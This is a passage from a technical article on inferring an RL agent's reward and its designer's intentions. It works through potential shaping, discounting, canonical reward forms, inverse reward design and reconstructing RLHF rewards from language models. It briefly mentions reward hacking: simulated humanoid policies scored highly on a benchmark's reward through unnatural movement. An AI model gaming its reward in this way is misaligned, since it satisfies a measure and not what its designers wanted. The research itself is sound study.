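| 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.009 |
| 0.9 (correct) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 2 | −0.1 |

An analyst who sets γ too low finds what looks like a small bonus for progress towards the exit, and one who sets it too high finds what looks like a fine for entering B. Someone trying to list the terms in a designer's reward could easily mistake either for a real term.

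### The wrong transition probabilities

If the reward can depend on the next state, S′-redistribution causes the same difficulty when the transition probabilities change. Skalse and Abate prove that some pairs of rewards that fit a policy under one set of transition probabilities are as far apart as possible under any other set, even if the probabilities differ only slightly and in a single state.

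When the sticky exit door opens 80 per cent of the time, a reward of 1 for getting out is equivalent to a reward of 26 for getting out and a penalty of 100 for failing, since both average 0.8 per attempt. If the door wears slightly and opens 79 per cent of the time, the first reward averages 0.79 per attempt, but the second averages 0.79 × 26 − 0.21 × 100 = −0.46. An agent trained on the first keeps trying the door, while an agent trained on the second never tries it.

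In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent moves around a slippery grid whose edges join up. When it tries to move right, it goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other directions work the same way. One designer gives a reward of 1 for any movement to the right and −1 for any movement to the left. Another designer could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for the left. Both rewards average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down, so they produce the same behaviour. If the floor stops being slippery, the diagonal moves never happen, and the agent goes right under the first reward but left under the second.

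An analyst who assumes the wrong transition probabilities when inferring the reward runs the same risk. For example, a driving agent's reward may be hard to recover using a simulator with slightly inaccurate tyre grip.

### Whether the worst cases are likely

A natural objection is that nobody would choose a reward with a potential of 20 in room B, or a fine of 100 for a stuck door, when a single reward of 1 explains the behaviour equally well. The theorems describe which rewards fit the data, and a sensible analyst might never select the bad ones.

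Skalse and Abate consider this objection and say that the analyst needs both an assumption about the true reward and a sensible rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Together, these mean always choosing from a restricted class of rewards that is sure to contain the true one. The assumption alone is not enough, because every true reward produces the same policy as some other reward that leads to very different behaviour after the change. If the analyst has only the rule, the designer may have written a different reward from the one it picks.

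Two such restrictions make their theorems inapplicable. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, S′-redistribution on its own can't change them, so the sticky-door problem disappears. If the reward is zero except for a single transition, no two rewards in the class differ by potential shaping. In the two rooms, the second restriction would also let the analyst recover the discount factor as well as the reward. If the only reward is for leaving B, the advantage of waiting in A divided by the advantage of waiting in B equals γ, and the observed values give 0.09/0.1 = 0.9.

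A total reward with several terms does not belong to this class. An analyst who suspects shaping or step penalties can't assume a single rewarded transition, because that would rule out the terms in question. Restrictions also don't guarantee safety, because within any restricted class the strict standard still requires the wrong transition probabilities to have the same effect on a Boltzmann-rational agent's policy as a change in β.

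A milder assumption can still help a lot. In the table of assumed discount factors, the analyst fixed the reward for waiting at zero, and an error of 0.01 in γ changed the answer by less than a tenth. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build a general guarantee on this idea. They observe an entropy-regularised agent in one environment and want a good policy for another, which may differ in its transition probabilities, discount factor and weight on randomness. They choose a reference policy and fix the average immediate reward it would earn in each state. Only one reward function then fits the observed agent, and the remaining task is to estimate it accurately.

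The obvious procedure is to estimate the reward from the first environment and then solve the second as if the estimate were correct, but any error in the reward then carries over into the new policy, roughly in proportion to its size. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together. They show that this cancels the proportional part of the error from the first environment's value equation and leaves a part that shrinks faster as the estimate improves, though other sampling errors remain. They also bound how much reward the resulting policy loses for a given amount of data, and their tests on a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory.

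These guarantees require the reward to depend only on the state and action and to be the same in both environments. The data must also cover the situations the new policy leads to. Most importantly, the fixed averages must be correct. Suppose a designer trained the first agent on the reward with Φ(B) = 20, then reused the same numbers to train a second agent at γ = 0.89. The second agent would stay in B forever. An analyst who had fixed the reward for waiting at zero would recover a reward of 1 for leaving and predict that the second agent leaves. More data from the first agent would never correct this prediction.

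A second observed agent can replace this assumption, as an earlier section explained, though only if its surroundings differ enough from the first agent's.

Some experimental evidence supports optimism about behavioural models in general. Chan, Critch and Dragan, cited by Skalse and Abate, found that a wrong model of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that these errors shrink as the model improves. For an analyst with a reasonable model and a well-founded rule for choosing a reward, the worst cases are probably rare. But the analyst can't verify this from the policy, because rewards that transfer badly fit it as well as those that transfer well.

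### Agents that discount in other ways

All three behavioural models assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by the same factor γ. Psychologists find that people's behaviour is better described by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. An agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores everything later doesn't discount exponentially either.

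Agents that discount non-exponentially can change their minds merely because time passes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person who can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, then exercise for −16, then receive benefits worth 30. At either of the first two stages, the person can go home for 0 instead. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 gives the three stages weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which is better than going home. After buying, exercise has a weight of 1 and the benefits have a weight of 1/2, so continuing is worth −16 + 15 = −1, which is worse than going home. Only exponential discounting always avoids such reversals.

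"Optimal" could then mean several things. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan and exercises. A naïve agent buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it never buys the membership.

Skalse and Abate define a Boltzmann-style noisy version of each agent. For the naïve and sophisticated versions, they prove that the policy identifies the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping, which lowers the value of every action in state s, as that kind of agent calculates it, by Φ(s). The required reward changes exist for every Φ, and one can find them by working backwards from the end of the task. But they have no simple formula like γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), because the change needed at each step depends on what the agent plans to do later. The results cover only tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps, and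 they leave open the exact answer for resolute agents.

In the gym example, very different rewards can produce the same policy. The naïve agent values buying the membership at 1 and exercising at −1, with going home at 0 in both cases. Suppose instead that buying gives a reward of 1, exercising gives −1 and the later benefits are worth nothing. The naïve agent values every action as before, so its noisy policy is the same. An analyst can't distinguish someone who values fitness but procrastinates from someone who enjoys buying memberships and gets nothing out of exercise.

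An agent that discounts exponentially at γ = 0.9 values exercising at −16 + 27 = 11 under the first reward and −1 under the second, so it exercises under the first and goes home under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every task that ends within a fixed number of steps, provided the observed agent's weight on a reward one step away differs from γ. In such a task, each reward shares its noisy policy with another reward that has different optimal policies under exponential discounting at γ.

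This matters less for most trained agents, because standard algorithms discount exponentially and the training code usually gives the value of γ. It does matter for agents with a short planning horizon, and it would matter to anyone who applied these methods to the people who design agents.

### When the analyst knows nothing about how the agent plans

In the cases so far, the analyst had a behavioural model, even if it was wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an analyst could infer without one in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They have people in mind, whose biases nobody can list completely, but their argument applies to any agent.

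They start by treating behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward and a planner. The planner is a function that maps a reward to a policy, so it includes all of the agent's skill and biases. The observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly and wants to factor the policy into a planner and a reward.

Without further assumptions, any reward is possible. For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that ignores its reward and always returns that policy. In the two rooms, all of these pairs produce an agent that always goes:

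| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| maximises the return | 1 for leaving B |
| minimises the return | −1 for leaving B |
| ignores the reward and always goes | 0 everywhere |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for going in either room |
| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for going in either room |

The second row is an anti-rational agent, which wants the opposite of what the first agent wants and always chooses the actions that are worst for getting it. In general, reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back leaves the policy unchanged. Watching the agent in more environments may not help, because the anti-rational agent can behave exactly like the rational one in all of them. Acting on the wrong reward can have severe consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that any policy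 chosen without knowing the reward will, under some reward, have a shortfall at least half as large as the largest possible.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Any compatible pair gives the policy in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Conversely, a few lines of code turn the policy into any of the last three pairs in the table, so those pairs are almost as simple as possible. Reversing both signs also takes only a few lines, so the anti-rational pair is about as simple as the true one.

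Finally, the true account of a person is probably much more complex than the trivial ones. It would have to describe the person's biases, including, for example, exactly how much an irrelevant number shifts the price they will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts the price of wine less. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this requires information that isn't in the policy. They support this with the fact that people disagree with one another, and sometimes with their earlier selves, about what counts as rational. If they are right, a preference for simplicity favours the trivial accounts over the true one.

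This part of the argument depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the true pair could have the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and assume a "reasonable" language in which the short steps are short. That seems fair, since only someone who already knew the right answer could contrive a language to favour it.

They leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that did not come from observing behaviour alone. A modest set of such assumptions, with enough data, might be sufficient. One approach is to start from a noisily rational planner and let it adapt to the agent's systematic errors. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn the planner from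 data.

### How far the argument applies to a trained network

For a trained network, the planner is the training algorithm, which takes in a reward and produces a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that the probability of a policy given a reward is undefined until someone assigns probabilities to the possible planners. An analyst with the training code can do this. The code maximises the reward it receives, which rules out both the anti-rational agent and the planner that ignores the reward. The ambiguity from earlier sections, such as potential shaping, remains.

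Part of the sign problem in this case is also only a matter of convention. One designer may write rewards to be maximised, and another may write costs to be minimised. A reward of 1 is equivalent to a cost of −1, so an analyst who knows which convention the code follows can convert between them.

The argument from complexity also changes for a trained network, because "run this code on this reward with this random seed" can be a very short description of all its weights, even if there are billions. The true pair is then close to the simplest, unlike the true account of a person. Simplicity still isn't enough to identify it, because the trivial pairs never need a description much longer than the policy's shortest one. But if the policy's shortest description is the training recipe, a short program for a trivial pair would contain that recipe, including the designer's reward. Nobody has a general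 method for finding such programs, though.

An analyst can know the training code and still lack an accurate formula for how rewards turn into policies, because the result also depends on the random seed, the network's size and when training stopped. An analyst who uses the Boltzmann-rational formula in place of the real algorithm can be sure of the right policy ordering only if the difference amounts to a change in β, which there is little reason to expect of a half-trained network. Running the actual code on each candidate reward and comparing the resulting agents with the observed one is safer but takes much more computation.

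The code also shows only what the network was trained on. Someone who asks what goal the network itself pursues in situations unlike its training is asking about a planner inside the network that nobody wrote down, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies in full.

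## From a recovered reward to its separate terms and the designer's intentions

An analyst who knows the total reward exactly, perhaps from an accurate value network, can work out what the agent earns on every step. They still don't know which part of each number expresses the task, which part is a training aid, or why the designer included either.

### One sum, many possible terms

As the first section explained, a designer could move any amount from one term to another without changing the agent. In the two-room example, three terms (task reward, shaping and penalties) each assign a number to four possible steps, so there are 12 unknowns, but the total reward gives only four equations.

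A total reward might give 0.45 for going from A to B, 0 for waiting in A, 0.5 for leaving B and −0.05 for waiting in B. The designer may have written a reward of 1 for leaving B and added potential shaping with Φ(B) = 0.5. They may equally have written a reward of 0.5 for leaving B, a bonus of 0.45 for reaching it and a penalty of 0.05 for waiting there, without knowing about potential shaping.

Assumptions about the form of the terms can narrow this down. Suppose the analyst assumes that the task reward is a single prize for leaving B and that everything else is potential shaping. Waiting in A earns 0, so Φ(A) = 0. Going from A to B earns 0.45, so Φ(B) = 0.45/0.9 = 0.5, and the prize must be 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Waiting in B should then earn −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05, and it does. If the fine had been 0.07, no potential would have fitted. The match is evidence of shaping, because a designer who picked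 the bonus and the fine separately would be unlikely to produce it by chance. But this check requires knowing the total reward, because the agent's behaviour is consistent with every potential.

Knowing the list of terms also helps, provided that they vary independently, but in practice they often overlap. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs, which both cover damage to the car. If every crash cost the same to repair and nothing else needed repairing, the analyst could find only the combined penalty for a crash. Even when the analyst can find a term's weight, it doesn't show why the designer included the term. Lunar Lander's designer could have penalised firing the engine to save fuel, or only to stop the agent from firing in useless bursts.

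### Picking one reward from each set

An analyst who can't identify the designer's reward may still want one definite reward to work with, such as the canonical form from the previous section. Several rules can choose one. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) requires such a rule to be linear, to change a reward only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, and to give two rewards the same canonical form exactly when they differ only in those ways.

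One rule that qualifies is value-adjusted levelling. The analyst picks any policy π and computes

c(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV_π(s′)] − V_π(s)

This is the advantage of action a under π, which shaping doesn't change. Averaging over the next state removes any S′-redistribution as well.

Another rule is to choose the reward with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squares. In the two rooms, shaping the task reward with Φ(A) = a and Φ(B) = b gives the four rewards 0.9b − a, −0.1a, 1 − b and −0.1b. The sum of their squares is smallest when a is about 0.875 and b is about 0.982.

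| Room | Action | Levelling, π always goes | Levelling, π picks at random | Levelling, π always waits | Smallest norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | go | 0 | 0.074 | 0 | 0.009 |
| A | wait | −0.09 | −0.074 | 0 | −0.088 |
| B | go | 0 | 0.091 | 1 | 0.018 |
| B | wait | −0.1 | −0.091 | 0 | −0.098 |

The rewards in all four columns produce the same agent. Levelling with a policy that always waits returns the designer's task reward only because waiting really has zero reward here. If the designer had penalised every step by 0.1, the same rule would return a prize of 1.9 and no penalty. This is the familiar confusion between time penalties and prizes.

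Jenner and colleagues explain the smallest-norm form by an analogy with physics, treating states as points and possible steps as arrows between them. A potential shaping term is then a discounted version of a gradient, like the pull of gravity on a hillside, where the energy a walker gains or loses depends only on the start and the finish. They also define each state's discounted divergence as the sum of the rewards on steps out of it minus γ times the sum of the rewards on steps into it. They prove that every reward splits in exactly one way into a gradient and a remainder with zero divergence, and that this remainder is the smallest-norm form. In room B, for example, the smallest-norm rewards on the steps out add up to 0.018 − 0.098 = −0.08, and 0.9 times the sum for the steps in is 0.9 × (0.009 − 0.098), which also rounds to −0.08, so the divergence is zero up to rounding.

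This unique split is not necessarily the one the designer made. The plain task reward contains no shaping, yet the rule splits its reward of 1 for leaving B into 0.98 for the gradient and 0.02 for the remainder. The result is a large shaping term that nobody wrote. The split is unique only because the rule minimises a sum of squares, with a weight on each step that someone has to choose. If waiting steps count 100 times as heavily as the others, the remainder for leaving B rises from 0.02 to 0.58, although the designer has changed nothing. The canonical form is therefore an arbitrary convention, like the choice of gauge in physics.

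Canonical forms are still useful for comparing rewards. Compared number by number, the task reward is about 1.01 away from its shaped version with Φ = V\*, although both produce the same agent. It is only 0.05 away from a reward that adds a fine of 0.05 for waiting in B, although that reward produces a different agent. The previous section's distance, with levelling by the policy that always goes, is 0 for the first pair and about 0.10 for the second.

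Skalse and colleagues tested how well such distances predict the loss from optimising the wrong reward, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation was 0.856 for a distance based on levelling, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, two earlier distances that don't remove S′-redistribution. In a continuous task with a simulated robot arm, estimates from samples were much rougher. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The reward with the opposite sign was still further away, at 1.71. Such distances ignore shaping by design, so they can't show whether a guessed reward has the right shaping terms.

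### The most readable reward

In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) search for an equivalent reward that people can read more easily. They score each reward and look for the potential that produces the equivalent reward with the lowest score. One score is the average absolute size of the reward, which favours sparse rewards that are zero on most steps. Another is the average change in reward from one step to the next, which favours smooth ones. They also try a logarithmic version of each. The search only needs to evaluate the original reward, so it works even if that reward is a neural network.

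Jenner and Gleave first tried the search on a 10-by-10 grid with two simple rewards, one for reaching a goal square and one for following a diagonal path to it. They disguised each reward with shaping based on the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, or random numbers. The search recovered something close to the original reward every time. It did much worse on rewards that other algorithms had learned from demonstrations or from comparisons between behaviours, which remained hard to read. In mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley, the learned rewards became clearly simpler but stayed noisy. Shaped versions of the true reward came out without this noise, so Jenner and Gleave think it shows real errors in what the algorithms learned.

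The most readable reward may not be the one the designer wrote. In the two rooms, the absolute values of the task reward add up to 1. Shaping with Φ = V\* lowers the sum to 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19, the smallest any potential can give, so the search would return two small penalties for waiting and no prize. Counting non-zero entries would favour the task reward, which has only one, but gradient descent can't minimise a count, so Jenner and Gleave use absolute values. Their grids probably avoid this problem because removing the prize would put small penalties on hundreds of moves.

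### The written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted

Designers can fail to write down what they want, and an analyst inferring their intentions has to allow for this. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. It assumes that designers are more likely to write a reward that leads to behaviour they like in the environment they have in mind.

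In their model, a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let w be the weights the designer wrote and w\* the weights that express what they want. Let x(w) be the average total of each feature when an agent trained on w acts in the training environment. The probability that the designer writes w is then

P(w | w\*) = exp(κ w\*·x(w)) / Σ exp(κ w\*·x(w′))

The sum runs over every w′ that the designer could have written. The number κ does for the designer what β does for a noisy agent, so a larger κ means that the designer more reliably picks a reward that works. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible intention:

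P(w\* | w) ∝ P(w | w\*) P(w\*)

In the two-room example, suppose a designer can reward either leaving B or waiting. An agent that starts in A has a discounted exit count of 0.9 if it is rewarded for leaving and 0 if it is rewarded for waiting. If the designer values the exit at 1 and κ = 5, they reward leaving with probability e^4.5/(e^4.5 + 1), or about 99 per cent. If they value it at −1, the probability falls to about 1 per cent. A designer who wants the agent to exit is therefore about 90 times as likely to reward leaving as one who wants it to stay.

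Now suppose another building has a cellar. No agent can enter a cellar in the first building, so a designer who thinks the cellar is dangerous and one who doesn't care about it would be equally likely to write the same reward for that building. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence that the cellar is safe.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this reasoning in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot had to reach a target while avoiding grass. The designer's training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 5 per cent lava, which the designer had forgotten to mention. A robot that took the written reward literally sometimes drove through the lava. Another robot sampled possible intended rewards from the model and planned for the worst of them on each step. It reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate sensor for each type of terrain. It also avoided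 squares where two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings.

The task was harder when the robot saw each square only as 50 raw numbers. The method still helped if the designer's reward was a simple function of those numbers. Every method did much worse if the reward relied on a classifier that sorted squares into the three known types. Planning for the worst case also has a drawback, since the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold too.

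The written weights enter the formula only through x(w), which describes the agent's behaviour in the training environment. Two written rewards that produce the same behaviour there are therefore equally good evidence for any intention. Under this model, an analyst who already knows the agent's policy learns nothing more about the designer's wishes from the exact total reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the written reward as merely a statement about what behaviour is good in the training environment.

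That conclusion depends on what kind of mistakes the designer makes. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the same assumption about the designer but allows any set of intended rewards over which Bayesian inference is possible. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead models the written reward as a random approximation of the true one, and assumes the approximation doesn't otherwise depend on the environment. Evidence about how people write rewards can help decide between these models.

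### When the best reward isn't the designer's objective

A designer can have good reasons to write a reward that differs from what they want. In 2009, Singh, Lewis and Barto asked which reward a designer should give to a particular agent, if the designer will judge the result by some separate score M. The answer is called the optimal reward:

r\* = the reward r that maximises E[M], when the agent trains on r

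If the agent can find the best possible policy and M can be written as a reward, the designer can do no better than to use M itself. An agent with limited abilities may score higher on M with a different reward. Sorg and colleagues later studied how to search for one.

For example, suppose the agent from an earlier section that plans only one step ahead breaks ties at random. It averages 0.82 by the designer's measure when trained on the task reward alone, and 0.9 when the designer adds a bonus of 0.45 for going to B. The bonus makes the agent better at what the designer wants, even though the designer places no value on being in B.

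Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, give a stranger example from a problem called Hungry Thirsty. An agent lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its thirst returns at random. The designer's score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. The best reward that Singh, Lewis and Barto found was:

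| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Taken as a statement of values, this reward would mean that a well-fed agent should preferably be thirsty. The score doesn't mention thirst.

Booth and colleagues also show that the best reward depends heavily on the agent. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards for this problem and ranked the rewards by the resulting scores. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07. One reward gave an average total score of 232,055 with one deep learning algorithm and 107 with another. Part of a recovered reward may therefore reflect quirks of the algorithm the designer used.

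Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the agent is limited in the optimal reward problem, whereas the designer is limited in inverse reward design. If a written reward looks odd, the designer may have been compensating skilfully for a weak agent or may have made a mistake. The analyst has to separate the designer's aims from their competence, which applies the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised to the designer.

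### How people write rewards

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts, 92 per cent of whom had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They then gave 30 other people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to train the best agent they could for the Hungry Thirsty task. Participants chose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings. They knew the score they were aiming for, and every available algorithm could learn from that score directly, yet 97 per cent added shaping. A shaping term is therefore poor evidence that the designer needed it.

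Of the 30 final rewards, 25 led to the intended optimal behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 still did when they were in opposite corners. The 11 rewards that succeeded in the easier layouts but failed in the harder ones fit inverse reward design well.

The other five didn't work even in the easier layouts, and interviews suggest a systematic cause. Most participants (83 per cent) ranked the four combinations of hunger and thirst from worst to best and numbered them accordingly. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under that reward function is to stand by the water and drink forever. The simple error model of inverse reward design doesn't include this kind of mistake,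 and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic errors to later work.

Published rewards for self-driving cars look just as odd when taken literally. Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car would have to crash before parking it would earn more reward than driving. Suppose a reward gives 100 for completing a trip, −50 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked. Driving and parking then have the same expected reward when one trip in three succeeds, which means one crash for each trip's length of driving. Under even the most cautious of the nine rewards they could analyse this way, driving would still have earned more than parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. This doesn't show that the designers thought such a crash rate acceptable, because a low collision penalty can keep an unskilled agent from learning that the safest choice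 is never to move.

In a newer study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the same aim and still got very different results. They asked the practitioners to tune the eight weights of Lunar Lander's reward to match an expert who wanted the lander to touch down on the pad. All 11 could see which flight the expert chose from each recorded pair, and the return that their current weights gave to each flight. Six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert overall.

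Agents trained on this group's final weights landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the five people without the score. Given the standard error in the smaller group, it must have contained one person whose reward worked almost perfectly and four whose rewards almost never did. People in both groups worked hard at it, with an average of 44 adjustments with the score and 50 without. An analyst who inferred the designers' aims from the behaviour of those agents would have found several different aims where there was only one. (In an earlier study of the same kind of score, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), practitioners only had to choose between finished rewards.)

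Language models now write many rewards as well. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model proposes reward code, a training algorithm tests it, and the model revises it based on the results. Most of these rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. In one round of one system, agents trained on eight candidate rewards had success rates ranging from 0 to 89 per cent. A particular weight may therefore have been chosen only because it did well in such a comparison. The human designer's intention is in the task description and in the measure used to choose among the candidates.

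That measure can also fail to reflect what people want. For walking and crawling with a simulated humanoid, 9 of the 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward. Two of the researchers watched the recordings and rated all nine as unnatural. A hand-written policy that hopped backwards earned a comparable reward.

### Three designers with the same reward

Suppose Maya, Omar and Ruth each write the same reward for the two rooms: 1 for leaving B, −0.05 for waiting in B and 0 for everything else. Maya adds the penalty because fumes collect in B and she wants the agent to leave. Omar adds it because his agent lingers in B early in training and he wants it to learn faster. Ruth means to penalise the agent for blocking the corridor in A, but types B instead of A.

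If they use the same code and settings, they get the same agent, apart from random variation. They also get the same value networks, checkpoints and learning curves. None of this can help an analyst who already knows the reward, because the reason for the fine never enters the training process. For Maya and Omar, Bayes' rule gives

odds of Maya to Omar = prior odds × P(this reward | Maya's aim) / P(this reward | Omar's aim)

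and no data from the training run appear in it. The size of the fine might carry some information. If one in a hundred people worried about fumes would choose a fine as small as 0.05, compared with one in ten people who wanted faster learning, the number favours Omar's aim by ten to one. But those proportions have to come from knowledge of how people write rewards, and not from the agent.

Evidence from outside the training run, such as other rewards by the same designer, could separate the three. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has a designer write a separate reward for each of several environments and treats these rewards as independent evidence about one intended reward. Maya would include the fine in every building with fumes and in no others. Omar would include it where learning was slow. Ruth would be unlikely to repeat her typing error.

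The analyst could also ask each designer to react to a situation where the fine leads to bad behaviour. Suppose someone is standing in the doorway of B and the machine ought to wait, but the fine makes it push past. Ruth would notice that the fine was in the wrong room, Omar would happily delete it, and Maya would have to weigh the fumes against the collision. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) automates the search for such revealing situations. In tests with a simulated designer, the environments it chose led to better rewards than environments picked at random or for their apparent difficulty. One useful environment was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where driving looked easy but the car crashed.

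The code's history may also help identify which terms were only training aids. Omar could phase out the fine once the agent had learned, and he would have no reason to keep it after switching to a better algorithm. But a safety term can also change during training. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves, whereas a temporary aid would shrink.

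How the designers judge the finished agent also helps show what they want. If Maya's test reports include the time spent in B, she probably cares about it for its own sake. Knox and colleagues recommend that designers define the true reward and the shaping separately and report the return under each, which would largely settle the question. Common practice falls well short of this. Of the ten driving papers they studied most closely, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, rules for ending an episode and length of a time step.

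*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) lists several further reasons for changing a reward, including breaking a large task into smaller ones, testing whether an agent can learn a more complex environment, and theoretical interest. The simplest evidence of a designer's reason would be a written explanation, but this records what the designer believed the term would do, which may not be what it does. For example, the participant whose agent would have drunk water forever had explained the choice of numbers quite clearly. A comment saying "keeps the agent moving" beside the fine would point to Omar, although Maya could have written it too.

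## Reconstructing the training objectives of language models

Lunar Lander's reward is a few lines of code that anyone can read. A language model's reward often comes from another neural network, so even the designer may not know exactly what it rewards. Several research groups have tried to reconstruct such rewards from trained models' answers. These groups use new methods, but most of the ambiguity they face is another form of potential shaping.

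### The reward implied by two models

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a network called the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The designer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, give the standard objective:

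maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π is the model being trained, and π₀ is a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training. The penalty KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the answers π gives, so it grows as the model moves further from the reference. In this section, β is the weight on that penalty. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, so β here corresponds to 1/β in earlier sections.

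Some designers replace the human judges with an AI judge, or the reward model with an automatic check such as a unit test. The calculation below applies wherever they keep the penalty.

For each prompt, define

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

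r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

With this expression substituted for r, the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*), averaged over prompts. Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and the KL term is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. An analyst who has both the trained model and the reference model can therefore calculate the reward of every answer up to an unknown constant for each prompt, β log Z(x).

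Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and β = 0.5.

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Trained probability | β log(π/π₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.50 | 1 | 0.784 | 0.225 |
| Curt | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.173 | −0.275 |
| Rude | 0.20 | 0 | 0.042 | −0.775 |

Each number in the last column is 0.775 below the true reward, so the column gives the correct differences between answers but not the correct level. A designer who rewards politeness with 1, 0.5 and 0 gets the same model as one who punishes rudeness with 0, −0.5 and −1.

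More generally, an analyst can't recover any reward term that depends only on the prompt. A designer might subtract 5 from the reward for every answer to a question about weapons, hoping to steer the model away from the subject. The model doesn't choose its prompts, so the penalty wouldn't change the trained policy. An analyst could still compare how much the choice of answer matters for two prompts, and find, for instance, that politeness adds 1 to the reward in reply to a complaint and 3 in reply to a condolence. But the analyst couldn't tell which prompt's answers scored higher overall.

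The calculation needs the right reference model. Someone who has only the trained model and assumes the reference model gave all three answers equal probability would conclude that the reward for politeness exceeds the reward for rudeness by 1.46 instead of 1. The extra 0.46 comes from the reference model's existing tendency to give polite answers, not from the designer's reward.

### Credit for individual tokens

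A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a designer can reward it at each token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, treat this as a decision problem in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. There is no discounting, and the token that ends the answer leads to a terminal state. They show that for each token

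β log(π(a | s)/π₀(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s)

The value function V\* here includes the drift penalty. The last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = V\* and γ = 1, so the two models determine the token rewards only up to potential shaping.

For example, suppose a model solves a problem in two steps. It chooses the right or wrong method, then finishes carefully or carelessly, and the reference model makes each choice half the time. The designer gives a reward of 1 for a careful finish with the right method and nothing for anything else. With β = 0.5:

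| Step | True reward | β log(π/π₀) |
|---|---|---|
| Right method | 0 | 0.24 |
| Wrong method | 0 | −0.48 |
| Careful finish, right method | 1 | 0.28 |
| Careless finish, right method | 0 | −0.72 |
| Either finish, wrong method | 0 | 0 |

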